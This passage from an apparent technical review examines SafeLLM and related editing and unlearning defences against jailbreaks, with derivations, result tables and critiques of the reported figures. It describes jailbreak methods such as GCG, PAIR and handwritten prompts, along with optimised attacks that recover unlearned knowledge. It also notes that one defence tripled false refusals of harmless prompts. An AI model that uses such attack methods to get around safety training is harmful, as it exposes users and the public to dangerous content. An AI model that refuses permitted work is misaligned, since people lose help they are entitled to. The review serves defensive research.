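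The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that comes back. If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462 in this example, the effect would be 0.5.

Hase and colleagues then edited 652 facts at nine layers with ROME, a method that replaces a fact with a false one by changing one feed-forward layer's output weights. Tracing was a poor guide to where these edits would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

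Part of the reason may be that ROME works at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other versions of the task, including one close to unlearning that only lowered the probability of the true answer. Across all versions, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They also tried setting representations to zero, which is closer to what SafeLLM does, and again found no useful connection.

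Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers, because all layers add to the same residual stream. Many layers could therefore hold a given fact, even though only some do. This helps SafeLLM in one way, because an edit may work even if the tracer picks the wrong layer, but it also means that a successful edit doesn't show that the tracer was right.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a later study of models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right, suggests that how well tracing predicts editing success depends on the model. The correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Three ways of locating the facts broadly agreed in both models, so a faulty tracing method does not explain Dream's low correlation.

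The layer that causal tracing identifies can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris using three sentences, and located it at layers 12, 16 and 20. Jailbreaks change the wording far more, so a layer that SafeLLM selects for a word in one answer might matter much less when another prompt leads to the same word.

Alternatively, researchers may have been tracing the wrong thing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between parts of a model that look up a fact and parts that turn it into an answer. In its account, the early to middle feed-forward layers might add "plays basketball" to the model's representation of an athlete, and later parts retrieve this when someone asks which sport the athlete plays. Methods that trace the output tend to find the later parts. Editing those could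 block one route to the answer but leave the information available through others.

To test this, Guo and colleagues edited facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found the lookup layers for athletes by training simple classifiers on the model's internal vectors and checking at which layers the classifiers began to identify the right sport. Editing these layers made the old facts harder to recover through multiple-choice questions or further training. Editing the parts found by output tracing often did no better than updating the whole model, and sometimes did worse. SafeLLM's tracer is an output-tracing method, since it chooses a layer by its effect on one token's probability. Harmful instructions often have no single subject like an athlete, so it's less clear what a lookup layer for them would be.

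All these studies had to estimate where the model kept a fact. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this by choosing the location in advance. They trained a model on TOFU's retained authors, then taught it the authors to forget while updating only a random 10% of the value vectors. They then unlearned those authors by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning losses and two models, they found no significant difference between the two choices in how well the model balanced forgetting and retention. With negative preference optimisation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the combined score was 0.619 for the same vectors and 0.625 for the different ones.

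They also tested three existing methods of choosing value vectors in normally trained models. Random vectors beat all three in both models, though in Llama the best of the three methods came very close (0.525 against 0.529).

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used a similar design and reached a more favourable conclusion about localisation. They put the personal details of invented people into preselected weights of two OLMo models, then checked which weights each unlearning method changed. Each method's score was the chance that a randomly chosen weight holding the details to be forgotten would rank above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimisation, scored highest of the existing methods, at only 0.515. AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME, did no better.

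Boglioni and colleagues also built a method that was given the locations of the right weights, and it scored 0.915. After further training on other people's details, its models leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses. On phone and driver's licence numbers, it was about as resistant as SimNPO. The two methods use different losses, so the choice of weights may not be the only reason for the difference.

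The two studies can both be right, because Lee, Hwang and colleagues measured how well a model forgets and retains during unlearning, while the advantage in *LACUNA* was clearest after further training. The location of an edit may have little effect on what the model says at first but more on whether the old behaviour returns. That would matter for SafeLLM, because Li and colleagues say its forgetting is irreversible. However, the researchers in both studies deliberately confined the information to selected weights, and ordinary training may spread it much more widely.

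In their published ablations, Li and colleagues varied only the detector's $\alpha$ and the limit on how much the edit may disturb harmless behaviour. They did not compare their tracer with choosing layers at random or using one fixed layer for every word.

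## SafeLLM: changing the layer's weights

After choosing a harmful token and a feed-forward layer, SafeLLM changes the layer's output weights with a single formula instead of training. The formula is nearly the same as one from MEMIT, a method for editing facts. It suppresses the token on the prompts it targets while limiting the change on a set of harmless prompts. How well the edit carries over to reworded prompts, and how much it disturbs other harmless ones, depends on how similarly those prompts activate the layer. Li and colleagues don't specify several choices that anyone repeating the edit would have to make.

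### Deriving the formula

A feed-forward layer adds up its value vectors, each scaled by an activation coefficient. If the value vectors are the columns of a matrix $W_0$ and the coefficients form a list $k$, the layer's output is $W_0 k$. Researchers who edit models call $k$ a key, so in this section a key is the list of coefficients for the whole layer, not the input weights of one neuron.

SafeLLM puts the keys linked to the harmful token in a matrix $K$ and keys from harmless text in another matrix, $K_c$. A third matrix, $V_m$, holds the outputs that the layer should now give on the harmful keys. SafeLLM then looks for the change $\Delta$ to the weights that solves

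$$\min_\Delta \lVert (W_0+\Delta)K - V_m \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \Delta K_c \rVert \le \theta\, \lVert K_c \rVert$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The first part brings the outputs on harmful keys close to their targets, and the second limits how much the outputs on harmless keys can change. The solution takes four steps:

1. Let $E = V_m - W_0K$, which is the change that the edit should make on the harmful keys. The first part becomes $\lVert \Delta K - E \rVert^2$.
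2. Combine the aim and the limit in one expression, called a Lagrangian, where $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the cost of disturbing harmless outputs:
$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \Delta K - E \rVert^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert \Delta K_c \rVert^2 - \theta^2 \lVert K_c \rVert^2\right)$$
3. Set the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero, which gives $(\Delta K - E)K^\top + \lambda \Delta K_c K_c^\top = 0$.
4. Collect the terms in $\Delta$ and multiply by the inverse:
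$$\Delta = E K^\top \left(K K^\top + \lambda K_c K_c^\top\right)^{-1}$$

The limit $\theta$ does not appear in the result because it affects the edit only through $\lambda$. A stricter limit requires a larger $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ is zero if the best unrestricted edit already meets the limit.

The constraint limits only the total change in output over all harmless keys, although Li and colleagues say that it keeps harmless knowledge "strictly bounded". With 10,000 harmless keys of equal length and $\theta = 0.1$, the output on one key could change by ten times that key's length if the outputs on the other keys stayed the same. The limit is also relative to the size of the input, so $\theta = 0.1$ does not mean that outputs change by at most 10%.

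### The formula's origin in MEMIT

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, derived the formula to add thousands of facts to a model at once. Their version is

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

Here $K_1$ holds the keys for the new facts, and $R$ is the change needed in the layer's output for those keys, like $E$ in SafeLLM. $C_0$ represents what the layer already stores, and is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues estimated the average from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text and set $\lambda$ to 15,000. Replacing $C_0$ with $\lambda K_c K_c^\top$ gives SafeLLM's formula.

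ROME, the single-fact editor that Hase and colleagues used to test tracing, requires the layer to output the new value exactly. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that MEMIT relaxes this requirement and minimizes the squared error instead, so it can calculate many edits together. SafeLLM also minimizes a squared error.

The formula works well on simple facts. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J that replaced true facts with false ones, the new answer was more probable than the true one on 98.9% of the edited prompts and 88.6% of paraphrases. The edits also changed some answers about similar subjects, which should have stayed the same. The model preferred the correct answer on 83.5% of prompts about these subjects before the edits and 73.7% afterwards. Meng and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ protected other facts better but weakened the edits on both the original prompts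 and the paraphrases.

### A layer with two neurons

A made-up layer with two neurons and a single output number shows what the formula does. Suppose the output is the layer's contribution to the harmful token's logit, and the weights are $W_0 = (2, 1)$. The harmful prompt activates only the first neuron, so its key is $(1, 0)$ and the output is 2. A harmless prompt has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, and its output is also 2. The target for the harmful prompt is 0, so $E = -2$. With $\lambda = 1$,

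$$\Delta = (-2,\ 0)\begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = (-2,\ 1.5)$$

The new weights are $(0, 2.5)$. The table adds two prompts that the edit did not take into account.

| Prompt | Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmless, in $K_c$ | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Harmful, reworded | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Harmless, not in $K_c$ | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 2.5 |

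The edit works perfectly on the two prompts it was designed for, but on the reworded prompt it lowers the harmful token's score by only 0.7, from 2.2 to 1.5. Ignoring any effect on later layers, the edit makes the odds of the harmful token about 7.4 times lower on the original prompt but only about 2 times lower on the reworded one. The reworded key has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the harmful key but 0.96 with the harmless key that the edit protects.

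The last row shows a less obvious side effect. To keep the protected output at 2 without the first neuron, the formula raises the second neuron's weight from 1 to 2.5, so a prompt that activates only the second neuron now makes the harmful token more likely. The edit therefore changes neurons that were inactive on the harmful prompt, as well as deleting the weights that promote a word.

Now suppose the harmless key is also $(1, 0)$. The matrix in the formula then has no inverse, but minimising the loss directly still gives an answer. With $\lambda = 1$, both outputs fall from 2 to 1. With a limit of $\theta = 0.2$, which corresponds to $\lambda = 9$, both fall only to 1.8. No setting can suppress the word on one prompt and keep it on the other, because the layer receives the same key for both. For the edit to be selective and robust to rewording, a reworded harmful prompt must have a key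 close to the original's, and a harmless prompt must have one further away.

### How much of an edit reaches other prompts

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out the general rule for edits of this kind. If an edit targets the key $k$, the share of the change that reaches another key $k'$ is

$$p(k, k') = \frac{k^\top C^{-1} k'}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys of existing knowledge, as $K_cK_c^\top$ does in SafeLLM. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ reduces the influence of directions that are common in ordinary text. A share of 1 means that the other prompt gets the full change, and a share of 0 means that it gets none. In the example above, the reworded prompt has a share of 0.35.

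For a single harmful key, SafeLLM's formula gives the same shares for any value of $\lambda$. Loosening $\theta$ strengthens the edit's effects on the target, its rewordings and unrelated prompts by the same proportion, so it cannot make the edit more selective.

Translation is an extreme kind of rewording, and it can greatly reduce the share. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited facts in Llama-3.1-8B using English prompts and measured the share that reached their translations. It peaked at about 0.4 for German, near layer 12, and stayed below 0.08 at every layer for Hindi and Urdu. The change needed in the other language also often pointed in a different direction from the English one, so a larger share would only partly solve the problem.

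Even a modest share of the edit can change an answer. With AlphaEdit, a stricter method related to MEMIT, the new answer became more probable than the old one for 97.0% of English prompts and 89.6% of German ones on one dataset, but for only 54% to 59% of prompts in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. A jailbreak prompt in the original language might keep more of the edit than a translation does, but Li and colleagues do not report how similar the keys are with and without a jailbreak.

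Selectivity has the opposite problem, because unrelated prompts can have similar keys if they share words. In *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) compared prompts such as "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" with paraphrases and with similar sentences about other cities. In layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, the sentence about something else was closer to the prompt than the paraphrase was in 11% of cases. The problem was generally worse in the middle layers. They measured distances between layer outputs, not keys, so the figure is only a rough guide to how MEMIT-style edits would spread.

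Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, directly tested how shared wording affects edits. They used AlphaEdit, which tries to leave the outputs on existing keys unchanged, much like setting $\theta$ to zero. The model's most likely next token still changed on 56.6% of unrelated prompts that shared wording with the edited prompt, and on 49.3% of those with different wording.

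### How strict should the limit be?

Li and colleagues tested several values of $\theta$ on Vicuna-7B. AlpacaEval and VicunaEval measure the quality of answers to ordinary prompts by how often a judge prefers them to a reference model's.

| Limit | Attack success rate | AlpacaEval win rate | VicunaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 84.1% | 66.6% | 80.0% |
| $\theta = 0.1$ | 18.4% | 67.9% | 79.5% |
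| $\theta = 0.2$ | 3.1% | 68.8% | 76.4% |
| $\theta = 0.5$ | 1.3% | 45.8% | 54.6% |
| $\theta = 1.05\,\theta_0$ | 13.2% | 66.8% | 79.6% |
| $\theta = 1.1\,\theta_0$ | 2.2% | 69.2% | 77.3% |
| $\theta = 1.2\,\theta_0$ | 2.2% | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| $\theta = 1.5\,\theta_0$ | 1.6% | 61.1% | 72.7% |

Raising the fixed limit from 0.1 to 0.2 prevents most of the remaining jailbreaks but lowers the VicunaEval score by about three points. Raising it to 0.5 prevents few more and badly damages ordinary answers. There are no results between 0.2 and 0.5, so it is unclear where the severe damage starts. The small gains on AlpacaEval are probably noise, because suppressing harmful words is unlikely to improve ordinary answers.

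The last four rows use a limit calculated from the edit itself. Li and colleagues first find the best edit without any limit, $\Delta_0$, and then define

$$\theta_0 = \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 K \rVert^2}{\lVert K \rVert^2}$$

SafeLLM multiplies $\theta_0$ by a factor above 1 so that the limit isn't too strict, and concludes that this adaptive limit works better than a fixed one. The best adaptive setting beats the fixed limit $\theta = 0.2$ on all three measures, but by less than one point each. SafeLLM also tests more adaptive settings than fixed ones.

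The definition of $\theta_0$ is hard to reconcile with these results. It does not specify which keys $K$ contains. If they are the harmless keys, $\theta_0$ is the square of the ratio in the constraint. Without the squaring, $\Delta_0$ would already meet the limit, so any factor above 1 would allow the same unrestricted edit and all four rows should match. Squaring can make the limit too strict for $\Delta_0$ to meet. For example, if the unsquared ratio is 0.4, $\theta_0$ is 0.16, and a factor of 1.1 gives a limit of 0.176, which is below 0.4. The factors may therefore matter only because the definition squares the ratio and the constraint does not. If $K$ contains the harmful keys, $\theta_0$ doesn't measure the effect on harmless behaviour.

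The attack success rates are also inconsistent. In their main results for Vicuna, Li and colleagues report the same win rates as for $1.1\,\theta_0$, but a jailbreak success rate of 4.2% instead of 2.2%.

### Choices that Li and colleagues leave open

The most important missing detail is how to choose the replacement outputs $V_m$. MEMIT uses gradient descent to find a vector that, when added to the residual stream, makes the new fact likely across prompts that start with different random text. SafeLLM suppresses a word but has no obvious word to put in its place. DELMAN, a defence that uses the same formula, chooses outputs that lead to a refusal.

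Setting $V_m$ to zero worked in the two-neuron example because the layer had only one output number. In a real layer, it would remove everything the layer adds at that position, including anything that helps with grammar. A narrower option is to subtract only the part of the output that points along the harmful token's embedding, much as Duan and colleagues did with toxic directions. The layer would then contribute nothing directly to that token's logit on that key, but the rest of its output would stay the same.

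The choice of new target can make a large difference. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) used ROME to unlearn the invented authors in TOFU. With a "dummy" answer as the new target, the edited model passed the benchmark's statistical test for forgetting, but its general performance suffered. With an incorrect answer as the target, the model gave no output for many of the questions.

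It is also unclear how many layers SafeLLM edits. If it edits several, it has to divide the change between them, or the combined edit could overshoot. MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J in order. It gives each layer a roughly equal part of the change and recalculates the keys after each edit, because changing one layer alters the inputs to the next. Meng and colleagues found that spreading the edit over more layers made it more effective, more robust to paraphrase and more specific, while editing late layers worked considerably worse.

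Finally, Li and colleagues don't explain how to combine edits for different tokens. Their training data contains 520 harmful questions, so SafeLLM may need hundreds of edits. It could make them one after another, but each edit would disturb the earlier ones wherever their keys overlap. Hu and colleagues showed that this interference adds up and found overlapping keys in every layer of every model they examined. Most overlaps were close to zero, and larger models had less overlap, but Hu and colleagues note that ROME and MEMIT can make a model unusable after dozens or hundreds of successive edits.

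Putting all the harmful keys in one matrix and solving once would avoid the problem of order, but edits in the same batch can still interfere with each other. When Verma and colleagues tested batches of MEMIT edits on translated prompts, the combined leakage between different facts was 4 to 5 times as large as the intended effect in German, and 8 to 20 times as large in Hindi and Urdu.

*Editing as Unlearning* (2025) tested a third option, merging several questions into one edit. The table shows ROME's scores for unlearning 80 questions this way. Scores should be low for forgotten questions and high for retained ones.

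| Edits | Questions per edit | Forgotten | Forgotten, reworded | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.418 |
| 16 | 5 | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.667 |

Forgetting was nearly complete in all three cases, even on reworded questions. But with 40 edits, the model also lost almost everything it was supposed to retain, while with 16 edits it kept much more. The way SafeLLM combines its edits could therefore affect harmless behaviour as much as the limit $\theta$ does.

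## SafeLLM: results on jailbreaks, reworded questions and harmless tasks

In Li and colleagues' tests, SafeLLM's edit cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 72–90% to 4–8%. Rewording the questions hardly changed the result. However, three older defences that unlearn whole answers did about as well. Several figures for the unedited models also match another paper's results for a different model. Li and colleagues call the forgetting irreversible but report no attempt to reverse it.

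### Questions and jailbreaks

Li and colleagues tested SafeLLM on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-J-6B, using AdvBench's 520 harmful questions as training data. They made 15 jailbreak prompts using four methods. GCG uses a model's gradients to search for text to add to a question, while PAIR has a second language model revise the prompt repeatedly. The other two methods are random search and the use of handwritten jailbreaks from the website Jailbreak Chat. Each question appears in 16 versions, once alone and once with each jailbreak.

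One group of questions covers 100 harmful themes from AdvBench, in original and reworded form. Another has 350 new questions from StrongReject and GPTFuzzer, two sources of harmful test questions, and rewording these gave a further 5,600 prompts (350 × 16). Li and colleagues report 8,800 prompts in the main test set but don't explain the number. It would match 16 versions of each of 550 questions, made up of the 350 new questions and the 100 themes in two wordings.

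They don't say who or what judged the answers, and they give no error bars.

### Rewording the training questions

The table shows attack success rates for jailbroken questions on the AdvBench themes. Li and colleagues describe the supervised baseline only as training on high-quality labelled data, which presumably included refusals.

| Model | Training | Original questions | Reworded questions |
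|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None added | 84.1% | 86.9% |
| | Supervised | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| | DPO | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| | SafeLLM | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None added | 76.0% | 77.9% |
| | Supervised | 30.1% | 35.8% |
| | DPO | 8.8% | 15.5% |
| | SafeLLM | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-J-6B | None added | 82.3% | 86.0% |
| | Supervised | 34.6% | 50.8% |
| | DPO | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| | SafeLLM | 5.1% | 5.3% |

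SafeLLM's rate never changes by more than 0.7 points. If each figure comes from 100 questions with 15 jailbreaks, 0.7 points is about ten answers out of 1,500, which could easily be chance. DPO gets clearly worse on Llama-2 and GPT-J, and supervised training loses 16 points on GPT-J. This stability is SafeLLM's best result in the paper, since an edit to one layer could easily have failed on prompts that activate the layer differently.

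This test is limited because it changes only the question. The same 15 jailbreaks surround it, and a handwritten jailbreak is often much longer than the question. Methods that don't work at the token level can also be stable under rewording. In a very similar test with 20 jailbreaks, Zhang and colleagues found that Safe Unlearning's rate rose only from 1.4% to 2.3% on Vicuna and from 2.0% to 2.9% on Mistral.

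An average over jailbreaks can also hide how many questions still get a harmful answer in at least one version. Safe Unlearning's average was 1.4%, but Vicuna gave at least one answer that the judge marked unsafe for 34% of the questions, counting both wordings. Many of those answers gave no harmful details. Li and colleagues don't report this share for SafeLLM. With 15 jailbreaks per question, SafeLLM's 4.2% average on Vicuna could mean that about 4% of the questions get harmful answers under every jailbreak, or that 63% do under only one.

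It is also unclear where the harmful answers for training came from. SafeLLM changes the weights only after its detector flags the model's own answer, and Li and colleagues say they used no jailbreaks in training. Yet without a jailbreak, the unedited Vicuna gave harmful answers to only 5.0% of the training questions, or about 26 of the 520, so SafeLLM would have had very few harmful answers to trace. Either a few dozen edits protected Vicuna against thousands of jailbroken prompts, or the harmful answers came from another source, such as the uncensored models that the older defences used.

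### Comparison with the older defences

The next table covers the 350 new questions, again with jailbreaks. SR stands for StrongReject and GF for GPTFuzzer.

| Training | Vicuna, SR | Vicuna, GF | Llama-2, SR | Llama-2, GF | GPT-J, SR | GPT-J, GF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 79.7% | 72.0% | 84.1% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 76.2% |
| Supervised | 66.1% | 48.8% | 71.5% | 34.6% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
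| DPO | 21.9% | 11.7% | 24.5% | 12.7% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| Eraser | 8.7% | 7.3% | 8.1% | 8.2% | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| Safe Unlearning | 6.9% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 6.7% | 7.1% | 7.4% |
| CKU | 6.5% | 6.1% | 8.4% | 7.4% | 6.9% | 6.1% |
| SafeLLM | 6.2% | 6.5% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% |

SafeLLM has the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in three of the table's six columns, by 0.1 to 0.4 points, and ties with Safe Unlearning in a fourth. CKU does better on Vicuna with GPTFuzzer questions (6.1% against 6.5%), and Safe Unlearning does better on Llama-2 with StrongReject questions (6.9% against 7.9%). These two results contradict Li and colleagues' claim that SafeLLM "consistently achieves the lowest ASR across all model-attack combinations". The average rates over the six columns are 6.6% for SafeLLM, 6.9% for CKU, 7.0% for Safe Unlearning and 7.9% for Eraser.

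SafeLLM does slightly better on what appear to be the reworded versions of these questions. It has the lowest rate in four of the six columns, and its largest lead over the next best method is 1.1 points.

These gaps are too small to rank the methods. If Li and colleagues split the 350 questions evenly between the two sources, each rate has a margin of error of about one percentage point, and probably more because the same questions and jailbreaks recur. The judge adds to the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues used a safety classifier called ShieldLM, which was about 93% accurate on a set of jailbreak answers. An error rate of about 7% could account for much of the difference between 6% and 8%.

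Safe Unlearning weights every token of a harmful answer equally, so it is the closest these tests have to a control for token selection. Its average score is within half a point of SafeLLM's. SafeLLM's large lead over supervised training and DPO is therefore not evidence that tracing words to layers helps. Making harmful answers improbable by any of these methods seems to be enough.

Even the lead over DPO may depend on the test. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, which did not include SafeLLM in its comparison, DPO typically reduced the attack success rate to about 5% to 10%. Eraser and a similar method ranged from about 5% to several tens of percent, with rates near zero in a few settings.

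### Baselines that match another model

The figures for the unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat are hard to believe. Li and colleagues report that it gave harmful answers to 37.0% of the AdvBench questions without any jailbreak, but Zhang and colleagues measured a rate of zero, and Qi and colleagues found that the same model nearly always began its replies to harmful instructions with a refusal. The 37.0% matches Zhang and colleagues' result for a different model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Of the other four figures in the row, two also match that model's results exactly and two differ by less than a point.

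| Unedited model | AlpacaEval | VicunaEval | No jailbreak | Jailbreak | Reworded, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 in Li and colleagues | 93.6% | 87.5% | 37.0% | 76.0% | 77.9% |
| Mistral in Zhang and colleagues | 94.0% | 87.5% | 37.0% | 76.7% | 77.9% |
| Llama-2 in Zhang and colleagues | 74.0% | 76.3% | 0.0% | 30.3% | 34.8% |

The similarity goes beyond one row. On jailbroken GPTFuzzer questions, Li and colleagues report rates for Llama-2 of 78.3% for the unedited model, 34.6% after supervised training and 12.7% after DPO. Zhang and colleagues report the same three rates for Mistral, on questions from a different collection. For the unedited Vicuna on AdvBench, both papers also report 5.0% without jailbreaks and 84.1% with them.

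The exact matches are unlikely to be chance, because the jailbreaks are supposed to be different, and in one case so are the questions and the model. A mix-up involving rows from the earlier paper would explain them, but Li and colleagues don't mention taking any figures from it. SafeLLM's own rates show no such pattern, but the Llama-2 comparison with supervised training and DPO needs rerunning before anyone relies on it.

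Other figures are odd too. The unedited GPT-J has an AlpacaEval win rate of 92.0%, against 66.6% for Vicuna. GPT-J's public release is a 2021 base model not trained to follow instructions, while Vicuna is a chatbot, so Vicuna should score higher unless Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J first. SafeLLM's jailbreak success rate on Vicuna is also 4.2% in the main results but 2.2% in the test of the limit $\theta$, for what looks like the same setting. That gap is larger than nearly all of SafeLLM's leads over the older defences.

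### Harmless tasks

Li and colleagues' measures of ordinary performance include OpenBookQA, which has multiple-choice questions on elementary science, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after SafeLLM's edit. Higher scores are better, except for perplexity.

| Measure | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-J-6B |
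|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 66.6% → 69.2% | 93.6% → 89.1% | 92.0% → 91.6% |
| VicunaEval win rate | 80.0% → 77.3% | 87.5% → 82.7% | 89.3% → 88.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 34.7% → 34.7% | 33.6% → 33.6% | 32.4% → 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 36.3% → 36.2% | 37.2% → 37.2% | 36.5% → 36.5% |
| Perplexity on harmless text | 15.4 → 16.3 | 16.2 → 17.3 | 15.2 → 16.5 |

SafeLLM seems to reduce performance on harmless tasks only slightly. Perplexity rises by 6% to 9%, compared with 18% to 32% after supervised training or DPO. Llama-2 loses nearly five points on both win rates, and its VicunaEval score falls below those of the two baselines. Win rates are noisy, however. Zhang and colleagues based theirs on 100 and 80 prompts, and Li and colleagues don't state how many they used.

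The two question-answering benchmarks are of little use for comparing the methods, because no method changes the scores much; the largest loss is half a point. The benchmarks also evidently fail to detect false refusals. Safe Unlearning keeps Vicuna within 0.1 points of its original scores on both, yet it tripled Vicuna's false refusal rate in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues report no test of false refusals for SafeLLM, so it could have the same problem.

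The test questions may also overlap with the data used for the edit. Li and colleagues call OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA "the benign dataset" and name no other source for the harmless keys that the edit protects. If the keys came from these questions, stable scores would show only that the constraint worked on the data used to build it, not that it protects harmless behaviour in general.

Li and colleagues checked the edited Vicuna's knowledge of topics close to the unlearned answers. They asked it what computer viruses are, what succinylcholine is (a muscle relaxant used in surgery), and whether sexual assault is against the law. It answered all three correctly. The first answer is mildly encouraging because SafeLLM had suppressed the word "viruses" in a harmful answer, and the model could still use it in a harmless one. But three chosen examples are weaker evidence than a test set like the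 150 harmless questions that Lu and colleagues used to check Eraser.

### Improbable words and remaining knowledge

At one point in an answer to a GPTFuzzer question about forgery, the probability of the word "counterfeit" fell from 0.350 to $6 \times 10^{-9}$, a factor of about 58 million. The model could still choose a synonym or start the sentence differently, and this figure doesn't measure how likely either is. Whole-answer unlearning can produce drops of this size too. After Safe Unlearning, the probability of one token in an answer to a new question fell from 0.941 to $3 \times 10^{-11}$.

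The perplexities cover whole answers, and they are enormous. On harmful answers to the GPTFuzzer questions, Vicuna's perplexity rose from 16.2 to about 12 million. (Li and colleagues say in places that lower perplexity means stronger suppression, but they have this backwards.) Suppressing a single word would barely change the perplexity of a long answer. A rise to 12 million means that the average token became about 740,000 times less probable:

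$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{7}}{16.2} \approx 7.4 \times 10^{5}$$

The largest drop among Li and colleagues' examples is a factor of about 25 billion. Even if every suppressed token fell that far, more than half of the answers' tokens would have to be suppressed to give this average. So unless Li and colleagues calculated perplexity over selected tokens only, SafeLLM made most of the text improbable, including ordinary words. That may well help against jailbreaks, but it is closer to unlearning whole answers than to precisely editing a few harmful words.

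High perplexity on harmful answers also does not predict safety in these results. DPO raised Llama-2's perplexity on harmful answers to the StrongReject questions to 6.7 million, but jailbreaks still succeeded 24.5% of the time. On GPT-J with GPTFuzzer questions, DPO produced a higher perplexity than SafeLLM (4.4 million against 3 million) but also a higher attack success rate (14.6% against 5.7%). A model can assign almost no probability to one set of harmful answers and still write others, as OPT-1.3B did partway through gradient ascent.

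SafeLLM is less clear about what the edited models write in reply to harmful questions. Its examples list the suppressed words and their probabilities, or the answers the model is meant to have unlearned, but not the new replies. SafeLLM doesn't train the model to refuse, and it doesn't specify the replacement outputs. The replies could be refusals, harmless advice or nonsense, and a judge that checks only for harm would pass all of them.

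### The claim of irreversible forgetting

Li and colleagues use "irreversible" partly to mean that similar adversarial prompts can't bring the harmful answers back. The reworded questions are a relevant test of this, and SafeLLM does well but not perfectly, since 4.8% to 7.9% of the reworded jailbreaks still worked.

In its ordinary sense, the word is a claim about what someone could recover if they tried. Testing that claim would require at least further training on harmful or harmless data, quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision, which can blur small changes), and attacks optimised against the edited model. Li and colleagues report none of these tests. GCG and PAIR normally search for prompts that work on a particular model, but the team seems to have used the same 15 prompts throughout, and nothing indicates that it repeated the searches after the edit.

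Fixed prompts can make unlearning look stronger than it is. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) measured biology knowledge in a Llama-3-8B model after one unlearning method. An attack optimised against the model raised its accuracy from 27% to 62%, while two attacks limited to ordinary prompting recovered nothing. The study didn't include SafeLLM, so it shows only that an optimised attack, which SafeLLM's evaluation lacks, can reveal knowledge that fixed prompts miss.

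Li and colleagues also say that adversarial optimisation makes harmful content less likely to resurface, but their algorithm contains only the least-squares edit, with no adversary.

Another method, described in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, has a better basis for the word, at least mathematically. It applies a projection to the model's internal vectors in particular layers. A projection removes part of a vector, so vectors that differ only in that part become identical, and later layers can't recover the difference. The paper reports that the method withstood relearning attacks. SafeLLM's edit doesn't remove information this way, because it adjusts a layer's output weights without discarding any part of the residual stream.

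Nobody appears to have published a replication of SafeLLM or code for one. Wang and colleagues compared unlearning defences in January 2026, five months after SafeLLM's release, and included Eraser, Safe Unlearning and CKU but not SafeLLM.

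## DELMAN: linking harmful words in a prompt to a refusal

DELMAN edits feed-forward weights so that a harmful word in the prompt leads to a refusal, whereas SafeLLM makes a harmful word in the answer improbable. Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025) released DELMAN in February, six months before SafeLLM. DELMAN reduced the average success rate of three jailbreak attacks on Vicuna-7B from 82.1% to 6.7%. However, editing ordinary words instead of harmful ones protected Llama-2 almost as well, so choosing the harmful word may matter more for preserving harmless answers than for stopping jailbreaks. It is also unclear how well DELMAN works when a prompt avoids the edited word.

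### From a word to a refusal

DELMAN repeats the first four steps for each harmful question, then makes all the edits together:

1. GPT-4 picks out the word or phrase that makes the question harmful.
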